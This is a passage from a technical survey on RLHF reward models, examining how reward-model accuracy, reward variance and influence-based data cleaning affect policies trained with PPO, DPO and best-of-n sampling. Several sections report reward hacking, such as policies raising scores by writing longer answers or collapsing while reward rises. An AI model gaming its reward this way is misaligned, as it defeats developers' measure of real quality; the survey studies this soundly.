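The Car2Go label is still wrong. It pushes the reward model towards detail and away from relevance, but this policy's answers never differ in relevance, so only the push towards detail affects the policy. Cleaning by validation loss would remove the Car2Go pair and keep the other pair, which is the wrong choice for this policy.

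True reward alone is an incomplete target. Doubling all the scores usually raises it, because the policy then moves further from the reference policy, so a score based on $V$ would favour pairs that stretch the reward model's scale. Subtracting the KL penalty from $V$ gives a penalized value $J$, which avoids this. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derived its gradient for DPO, and the same algebra holds for any reward model and its optimal policy:

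$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r^*(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y),\, \nabla r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The gradient now uses the reward model's error in place of the true reward, so it is zero when the reward model is right. The toy reward model gives half a point per unit of detail, while the true reward gives one point, so the policy-level scores shrink to −1.8 and 1.6 but keep their signs.

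For a real language model, computing these scores would require samples from the trained policy and reliable judgements of their quality. Developers could instead reuse existing pairs, weighting each response by how much more often the trained policy writes it than the reference policy does. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights in a training method that corrects for errors in a preference model. The correction from each pair depends on the policy under training, so the same labelling error can matter a lot for one policy and hardly at all for another. The method caps the weights, because a response that the reference policy almost never writes can get an enormous weight. In robotics, *CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions to attribute a policy's performance to its training data.

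### Four responses

A smaller example shows why the size of the score gaps matters. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, which the reference policy produces equally often. Their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the reference policy's average reward is 1.5. A "flat" reward model scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which puts all six pairs in the right order. A "swapped" reward model scores them 0, 1, 3 and 2, which reverses the two best responses and gets one of the six pairs wrong.

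At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its score and rescales the results to sum to one. For the flat model, the multipliers are 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, so the policy barely changes and its expected true reward is 1.51. For the swapped model, they are 1, 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, so the policy produces the second-best response 64% of the time and the best one 24% of the time. Its expected true reward is 2.09, which is higher than the flat model's policy achieves even though the swapped model is less accurate.

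| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | True reward, $\beta = 1$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.01$ | True reward, best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6 of 6 | 1.51 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Swapped | 5 of 6 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.19 |

Best-of-four sampling reverses the result because it uses only the order of the scores. The flat model always picks the best of the four draws, while the swapped model picks the second-best response over the best whenever both are drawn. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 has a similar effect. Dividing the flat model's scores by 0.01 gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are the true rewards. The policy trained on the swapped model now writes that model's top-scoring response almost every time, and this response has a true reward of only 2.

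Much of the swapped model's advantage at $\beta = 1$ therefore comes from its policy moving further from the reference policy. Its policy has a KL divergence of 0.44, while the flat model's policy has almost none. At $\beta = 0.01$ the flat model's policy also reaches 0.44, and it then earns 2.49, compared with 2.09 for the swapped model's policy. A developer would prefer the flat model if they tuned $\beta$ separately for each reward model, but the swapped model if they kept $\beta$ fixed.

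Validation loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the reward gaps. If labels always favour the truly better response, the average loss over the six pairs is 0.68 for the flat model and 0.37 for the swapped model. This ranking matches that of the policies at $\beta = 1$ but not that of best-of-four. Influence scores estimate loss, so cleaning with them is less likely to produce a flat reward model than cleaning for accuracy, but it could favour the wrong reward model for best-of-n sampling.

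Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a PPO-trained policy falls short of the best available policy. One term in the bound is proportional to a similar measure, the root mean squared difference between the reward model's scores and the true rewards. That difference is 1.85 for the flat model and 0.71 for the swapped one. Reducing it tightens the bound, which is an argument for better reward models. But the policy may do much better than the bound guarantees, so cleaning can tighten the bound without changing the policy's actual performance.

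### Reward variance and slow training

In the four-response example, training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops long before that, and a flat reward model then causes a different problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them.

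They measure the spread of scores with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The mechanism is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable parameter for each possible response. Each response's entry in the gradient is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. If all the likely responses score about the same, every entry is close to zero and the policy barely changes at each step. More precisely, the gradient's length can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores. Razin and other co-authors had shown earlier that the gradient also vanishes for ordinary language models, which choose one token at a time.

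A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{1/3}},$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. High variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee fast progress, and the progress may be towards worse responses.

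Two further theorems cover the simpler policies with one parameter per response. In the first, Razin and colleagues build a perfectly accurate reward model that gives all responses to a prompt nearly the same score. Moving the scores closer together can make training arbitrarily slow. They also build a reward model that gives one good response a high score but ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order, so its accuracy is close to zero. It still trains the policy quickly if the policy already writes the good response reasonably often and the KL penalty is small. Similar pairs of reward models exist for almost any two levels of accuracy. Razin and colleagues conclude only that accuracy can't predict the result of training by itself, not that accuracy is bad.

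The second theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and one reward model gives a high score only to A while another does so only for B. A policy that often writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn slowly from the second, because nearly everything it writes gets the same low score. The opposite is true for a policy that often writes B, even if both policies start with the same true reward. Cleaning could therefore help one policy and do nothing for another trained with the same reward model.

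None of this applies to best-of-n sampling. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, because the response it scores highest also has the highest true reward.

### Experiments with accurate and inaccurate reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to provide a "gold" reward that stands in for true quality. They relabelled UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with this gold reward and trained reward models on 80% of its prompts. They used the remaining prompts to train the policy, Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

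The five learned reward models differed in where their training responses came from. Some prompts had on-policy pairs, with responses from the starting policy, and the others had off-policy pairs, the original UltraFeedback responses from other models. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It still ranks every pair correctly, because accuracy compares only responses to the same prompt, and their scores are scaled equally.

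| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

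Before measuring variance, the team put every reward model's scores on the same scale, using 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Reward variance is then roughly the share of the total spread that lies between responses to the same prompt, rather than between prompts. The rescaling is also why they flattened the rewards for only half of the prompts. It would have corrected a reward model that was equally flat on every prompt, like the one in the four-response example, but no single multiplier can correct one that is flat on only some prompts.

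Each policy was trained for six epochs with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and each run was repeated three times. The accurate but partly flattened reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on the gold reward itself also raised it more slowly than training on a learned reward model with higher variance.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to have high accuracy but low reward variance. They point out that the correlation with accuracy can change with the choice of reward models, so the negative correlations shouldn't be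 read as a general rule.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. When the policy trained on a learned reward model, its gold reward levelled off sooner than when it trained on the gold reward directly, and could eventually fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, as the policy trained on the flat model did in the four-response example. High variance therefore helps mainly in short training runs, although these are common in practice.

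The difference between on-policy and off-policy accuracy matters most when judging data cleaning. Of the five learned reward models, the one trained without on-policy data had the highest off-policy accuracy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises without a matching gain in quality. Min and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out pairs from existing datasets, as did Fein and Aranguiz-Dias. Those pairs would be off-policy for any policy later trained with these reward models, so the reported gains could overstate the benefit to that policy.

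In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate one. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those gains didn't carry over to the gold reward.

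Variance can't be the full explanation. In one check, Razin and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every reward model started with the same average reward variance. The bound on training time then gives no reason to expect different speeds, yet the original variance measure still correlated with the results. How variance is spread across prompts may matter, as may how closely the scores follow true quality. In preliminary experiments, neither enlarging the scores nor changing the KL penalty changed the pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the true gradient is small, sampling noise can dominate the estimate, and larger scores amplify that noise too. Lowering $\beta$ fixed the flat model in the four-response example because that calculation had no sampling noise.

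### Deleting pairs and reward variance

Razin and colleagues didn't study data cleaning, but their results suggest several ways in which it could change a policy without changing accuracy much.

Removing wrong labels should widen the score gaps. In the earlier example of a response that truly wins 95% of the time, reversing a fifth of the labels shrank the fitted gap from 2.9 points to 1.2. If the policy writes the two responses equally often, the reward variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so repairing the labels would raise it about sixfold, from 0.36 to 2.2, without changing the ranking. Wu's experiments are consistent with this, since randomly swapping labels shrank the gaps long before it reduced accuracy much.

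Whether cleaning helps the policy depends on where the label errors are. If they are spread evenly over all prompts, they shrink the reward gaps by a similar amount everywhere, and rescaling the scores or lowering $\beta$ has much of the same effect as cleaning. If careless raters labelled mostly coding prompts, the reward model would be flat on coding and sharp elsewhere, much like the half-flattened gold reward. Cleaning could then restore a training signal that rescaling can't, and the policy might improve more than one would expect from the change in accuracy. This is a prediction from the theory, and testing it would require training policies on both the original and the cleaned data.

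Deleting correct labels can also widen the gaps. Suppose ten raters compare two styles of answer and split seven to three because their preferences differ. The fitted gap is $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85. Deleting two of the three minority labels raises it to $\log 7$, or 1.95, which increases the reward variance about fivefold. Deleting the third leaves no opposing label, and the gap can keep growing until training stops. Influence-based cleaning is prone to deleting such labels because a label that contradicts the reward model's ranking has a large gradient. The higher variance would push the policy harder towards the majority's style, even though the raters only mildly preferred it.

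Deleting pairs can also flatten the reward model's scores. If the flagged pairs include most of the comparisons between detailed and brief answers, the reward model may stop distinguishing them. A policy whose responses differ mainly in detail would then get almost the same score for everything it writes. A different failure probably occurred when Driss and colleagues kept only the best 10% of their pairs. The test loss was so high that the reward model must have scored some rejected responses far above the preferred ones. Its scores may have varied plenty, but much of that variance came from such errors.

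Developers can check reward variance before they train a policy. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy and scored them. Doing this with the original and the cleaned reward model, on the same scale, would show whether cleaning had increased or reduced the variance. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes low reward variance as equivalent to a low expected squared margin between responses. The responses have to come from the policy, because a wide margin on the dataset's pairs doesn't guarantee a wide margin on the policy's. Checking whether any extra variance follows true quality takes more work, because someone has to judge the new responses.

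### Choosing comparisons for the policy

Developers can also try to improve the final policy by choosing which responses to compare, instead of cleaning the labels afterward. Feng and colleagues started from the mismatch between the gradients of the preference loss and the penalized value. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the preference-loss gradient depends on the difference between the true and predicted probabilities of winning. The gradient of the penalized value depends on the difference between the true and predicted reward gaps. Probabilities change little once a gap is large, so the preference loss gives too little weight to errors on pairs with large gaps.

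They compensate by sampling pairs with large gaps more often. Half the pairs come from the current policy as usual. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. In an idealized form of this scheme, the gradients of the preference loss and the penalized value point in the same direction, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the reward model's mistakes.

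Feng and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Anthropic's prompts, collecting new preferences in each round. Skywork, a strong reward model, supplied the labels and judged the results. After the second round, their policy had an average reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. It matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Every method used the same source of labels, so the improvement came from the choice of responses. However, this test is easier than one with human raters because the same reward model was both labeller and judge.

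Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, chose pairs from a fixed pool of responses before anyone labelled them. For a plan $D$ that sets how often to compare each pair, they proved that the gap between the DPO-trained policy and the best policy shrinks roughly as

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

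up to constant factors. The number of labels is $n$, and the matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each direction in parameter space. A dagger marks an inverse that ignores directions no comparison could reveal. The matrix $I(\theta^*)$, the Fisher information of the best policy, describes how strongly each direction affects what that policy writes. An uncertain parameter does little harm if it barely changes the policy, so the formula favours comparisons that reveal the parameters that do.

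Suppose the policy is nine times as sensitive to one of two directions as to the other. Splitting the comparisons evenly gives $9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20$. Putting three quarters of them on the sensitive direction gives $9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16$, which is the minimum. A developer who wanted to estimate both parameters equally well would choose the even split, and would need 25% more labels to get an equally good policy.

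The best policy is unknown before labelling, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy in its place. In simulations, this worked almost as well as using the best policy itself. Favouring the reference policy's more common responses did worse than choosing pairs uniformly, so comparisons also have to cover responses that the policy rarely writes but might learn to prefer.

They then trained language models using the comparisons they had selected. In a film-review task with only 175 comparisons, this gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence than using arbitrary comparisons. In a larger test, they selected either 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data and trained Pythia-2.8B on them with DPO. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with the dataset's preferred responses. Policies trained on the selected pairs had higher win rates than policies trained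 on the same number of arbitrary pairs at all three sampling temperatures they tried.

This resembles Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's comparison of targeted and random removal for reward models, but it evaluates a trained policy. It shows that choosing pairs for their effect on the policy can work better than choosing them arbitrarily, but not that a selected half works better than the full dataset. It also doesn't test the removal of bad labels. The theory assumes that every label follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the selection rule uses the two responses but not the label, so the Car2Go pair would be just as likely to be selected if its label were correct.

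## Policies trained on reward models of different accuracy

Cleaning can improve a policy trained by PPO or chosen by best-of-n sampling only by changing the reward model. Several groups have tested how much a better reward model helps by comparing policies tuned on reward models of different accuracy. None cleaned data with influence scores, so their experiments test only the link between reward-model accuracy and policy quality. Accuracy predicts policy quality well when some of the reward models are very bad, but poorly when all of them are reasonably good. Cleaning usually starts from a reasonably good reward model. Accuracy usually predicts policy quality better for best-of-n sampling than for PPO.

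### Ten levels of label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models that differed only in the share of training labels that were randomly flipped. Each was Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. Flipping labels is roughly the reverse of cleaning, although random flips do less damage than errors that are all in the same direction.

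With no access to true quality, they let each reward model take a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as imperfect proxies for it. That gives 90 combinations, but only ten tuned policies for each method. They measured how much of the achievable improvement a proxy delivers:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The policy $\pi_r$ is tuned on the proxy and $\pi_{r^*}$ on the gold reward model, with identical settings. If the average starts at 2 and rises to 6 with gold tuning but 5 with proxy tuning, the ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this the normalised drop ratio and use it to estimate policy regret, the loss from tuning on the wrong reward model. The division removes differences in scale between gold rewards.

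The reward models' accuracy was measured on RewardBench, and its 2,733 distinct prompts were also used for the policies. Best-of-n sampling drew 1,280 responses per prompt, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

| Link between accuracy and policy result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

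The last row shows how well accuracy works for choosing a single reward model. The policy trained on the most accurate one scores 1 if it is the best of the nine, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Choosing at random would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy does clearly better, but the most accurate reward model often didn't produce the best policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

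Wen and colleagues suggest that correlations are higher for best-of-n because it is a more local and stable form of optimization, choosing only among responses that the starting policy already writes. Results with a KL penalty partly support this. A penalty of 0.05 raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.48 to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40. These figures are also unstable, since the rank correlation for PPO without a penalty is 0.48 in this comparison but 0.61 in the main experiment, with the same reward models.

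Wen and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, they trained reward models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data. In the other, they trained the same kind of model on anything from a tenth of the data to all of it. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when only the data differed than when model size did. This is a reason to doubt accuracy as a measure of cleaning, because a reward model trained on cleaned data also differs from the original only in its data.

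### Better test pairs

The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts policy performance. Wen and colleagues found that using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When they fixed the number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, and made little difference for PPO.

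How informative a reward model's accuracy is also depends on the quality of the responses being compared. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor response for best-of-n, and on pairs of an excellent and a middling response for PPO. PPO optimizes harder and pushes the policy towards high-scoring text, so its reward model has to tell excellent responses from middling ones.

Matching the test prompts to the policy's prompts helped mainly for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in maths, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt reached at most 0.34. For PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from chat prompts can affect its answers to maths problems. However, the test prompts still matter for PPO, since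 rewriting more of them steadily weakened the rank correlation.

Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently help. It lowered the rank correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. Razin and colleagues' results had suggested that on-policy pairs would help more, but samples from the starting model may be very different from what PPO eventually produces.

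These results suggest that developers who plan to use PPO should test a cleaned reward model on pairs of excellent and middling answers to the prompts used in policy training. Min et al. chose their test pairs by response length or sycophancy, so their tests give little evidence of whether the reward model can identify the best answers.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to tune three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, on QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they stopped reward-model training at different points. The relevance models, for example, trained for 2 to 2,852 steps and were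 49% to 69% accurate. For every task and T5 size, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

Their explanation is that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, which makes the policy generalise worse. They didn't test this directly, and the available evidence gives it little support.

Chen and colleagues describe similar trends at all three policy sizes, from T5-small to T5-large, although the effect should grow with size if larger policies overfit more easily. They used only one reward-model architecture, so they couldn't check whether a larger reward model would make the problem worse. By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes for the same seven-billion-parameter policy and reports the best chat results with the largest. The policy trained with the smallest reward model, which also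 had seven billion parameters, tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

Training length is harder to assess because accuracy rose with it, so either could be responsible. Overfitting normally lowers accuracy on held-out data, yet the supposedly overfitted reward models had the highest held-out accuracy. They could still have become worse at judging the policy's own text, but nobody measured that. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) later trained reward models for one, two or three passes through the data. Among the nine reward models that suited their policy, extra training didn't noticeably hurt the resulting PPO policies, which scored 59.6 to 60.2 on average with two or three passes and 59.5 to 60.7 with one.

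The choice of checkpoint could explain much of the paradox. Chen and colleagues tested each policy at intervals and picked the best results, and their settings list a single random seed. Their evaluation models were only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best reward models under test. If all the reward models were equally useful and chance decided which one came out best, it would usually be one of moderate accuracy, because most of them are. They also stopped training when a policy moved too far from the reference policy, which could penalise a reward model that changes the policy quickly.

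The rewards don't show a common cause either. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a milder version of the effect in more recent work. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used them as reward models to train a story-writing policy. They saved one four-billion-parameter judge at seven points during its training. The second most accurate version, at 79.2%, trained a better policy than the final and most accurate version, at 82.3%. This supports trying a few late checkpoints as well as the most accurate one, but it is no reason to prefer reward models of only moderate accuracy.

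### Best-of-n and PPO on the same benchmark

*RM-Bench* (2024) shows that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains in code and maths. Malik and colleagues tested this connection on a much larger scale, with PPO as well as best-of-n.

RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, maths, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that hadn't yet been through preference tuning. The chosen responses' average score across seven standard tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score. They used a weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the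 choice of reward model mattered less.

They then ran PPO from the same starting model with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version tuned with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the reward models by how closely each one matched the policy.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | PPO result | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
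| Nine from the policy's own model lineage, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The first two rows show that the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on the range of reward models included. It is 0.88 across all twelve and −0.26 across the nine good ones, whose policies are so similar that the sign means little. A reward model scoring 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than one scoring 68.7. For best-of-n, the correlation across the same nine is 0.72, but it falls to 0.35 without the weakest reward model.

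The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-n results, yet their PPO policies were about four points worse than those from the nine matching reward models. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't eliminate the difference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward model had to come from the same branch of later training as the policy, not just the same pretrained model.

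Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they were built on, but they didn't show that this causes the gap. The Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-n sampling, so they could evidently rank the starting policy's responses. The problem must have arisen during PPO, perhaps because the policy moved to responses that the reward models scored less accurately, or because their scores gave it a weaker training signal.

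Mismatched lineage matters less for cleaning, since a developer would normally build the original and cleaned reward models from the same starting model. The flat PPO results matter more, because if a gap of almost 19 benchmark points between reward models has no visible effect on the policy, a gain of one or two points from cleaning is unlikely to have one either.

### Accurate reward models with different errors

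Later studies have tried to explain why accuracy predicts so little. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking errors barely affect training and others speed it up.

Suppose a policy gives a bad response 79% of the time, a mediocre one 20% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of −1, 0.8 and 1, so the average reward is −0.62. In the simple policy with one parameter per response, the mediocre response's parameter grows at a rate of 0.28 and the excellent one's at only 0.016, because that response is so rare. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would avoid this delay. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

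They also proposed a measure that ignores a misranking when every rejected response still scores below the policy's average, because training will generally move the policy away from those responses anyway. To test it, they used RLOO to train each of four policies with 13 reward models, running each combination three times, and used a separate reward model as the gold reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. By this reasoning, cleaning could raise accuracy by correcting misrankings that would have had little effect on the policy.

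*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) examined reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. RRM-32B more often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had explanations that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

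Across Lai and colleagues' reward models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average results, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if its explanation also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This increase is impressive, but it comes from a handful of reward models, some of which were trained to do well on the stricter measure. Fixing labels corrects which answer is marked as better but doesn't add the reason, so it may not prevent reward models from giving correct verdicts with explanations that don't match.

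Raychev and colleagues also found that the more accurate kind of judge usually trained the worse policy. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on human-written stories. The researchers then trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories, the judge picks one, and DPO trains the policy on that choice. In seven of eight comparisons, the gold judge gave a higher rating to the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

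The gold judge may have favoured policies trained with verdict-only judges, because it too gave only verdicts. In two of the comparisons, its ratings imply that those policies should win about 69% and 82% of the time. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model judge, they won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold judge rated higher began with the same line.

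Human judges avoid this problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed around people's judgments of the resulting policies. In the experiment, described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, nine reward models each chose from the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. DPO trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy on each set of choices, and people cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers. A benchmark built this way still doesn't predict policy quality in every setup. Malik and colleagues' three Llama-based reward models scored 63.2% to 63.5% on the benchmark's human-preference test, as high as any of the nine matching ones, but the policies trained on them with PPO were clearly worse.

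PPO results are sometimes easier to predict than best-of-n results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging answers by individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations are low, but higher than those for the two benchmarks it was compared with.

### What one or two points of accuracy could change

In the simplest case, a small gain in accuracy should help. Suppose a reward model's scores are the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues used this model to study overoptimization, solving it numerically, but for best-of-n sampling it has a simple exact solution. If $A$ is the accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own responses, then

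$$\mathrm{NDR} = \sin\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

A reward model with 70% accuracy yields 59% of the achievable improvement, and one with 72% accuracy yields 64%, so a two-point gain in accuracy would be worthwhile.

Real reward models often depart from this formula because their errors aren't independent noise. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, proxies with similar accuracy behaved very differently as $n$ grew. Under one gold reward, quality hardly fell, while under another it eventually declined for nearly every proxy. The formula leaves out the systematic errors that influence-based cleaning targets, such as a preference for long answers.

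Lai and colleagues provide a more direct example of a reward model becoming more accurate without improving the policy. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model to give correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 data from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy's average result fell from 58.1 to 57.6. With a 14-billion-parameter reward model, the same training raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points on three benchmarks, and the policy's average rose by 0.3. They also trained a version of the eight-billion-parameter model to give matching explanations as well as correct verdicts. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the verdict-trained version's on every benchmark, but its policy averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the verdict-trained version's policy.

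None of these comparisons isolates the effect of cleaning. Malik and colleagues' reward models differ in starting model, data, learning rate and training length. Lai and colleagues changed the training objective, and Raychev and colleagues changed both the objective and the form of the verdict. Wen and colleagues changed only the labels, but at random, whereas influence scores select particular pairs. A cleaned reward model's effect on the policy could be better or worse than its accuracy suggests.

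A small effect would be hard to detect because similar runs vary. Two of Malik and colleagues' nine matching reward models have the same listed starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes. One scored 60.0 on the benchmark and its policy averaged 59.5, while the other scored 59.1 and its policy averaged 60.3. The 0.8-point difference between the two policies is two thirds of the range across all nine. If policies trained on original and cleaned data varied as much as those nine, a developer would need to train about ten policies on each dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point improvement.

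## Label noise and overoptimization

Most comparisons so far measured policies at a single value of $n$ or the KL penalty, which could hide the main effect of cleaning. Removing wrong labels might improve responses slightly at every setting, or it might mainly postpone overoptimization, so that a developer can optimize the policy further before its true quality falls. Experiments with deliberately flipped labels suggest that removing random errors can do both. Much less evidence exists on systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, although these are probably more harmful when optimization is strong. The experiments compare noisy labels with cleaner ones and do not use influence scores to find the errors, so their results are closer to an upper bound on the benefit of attribution-guided cleaning than to a test of it.

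### The gold-reward experiment

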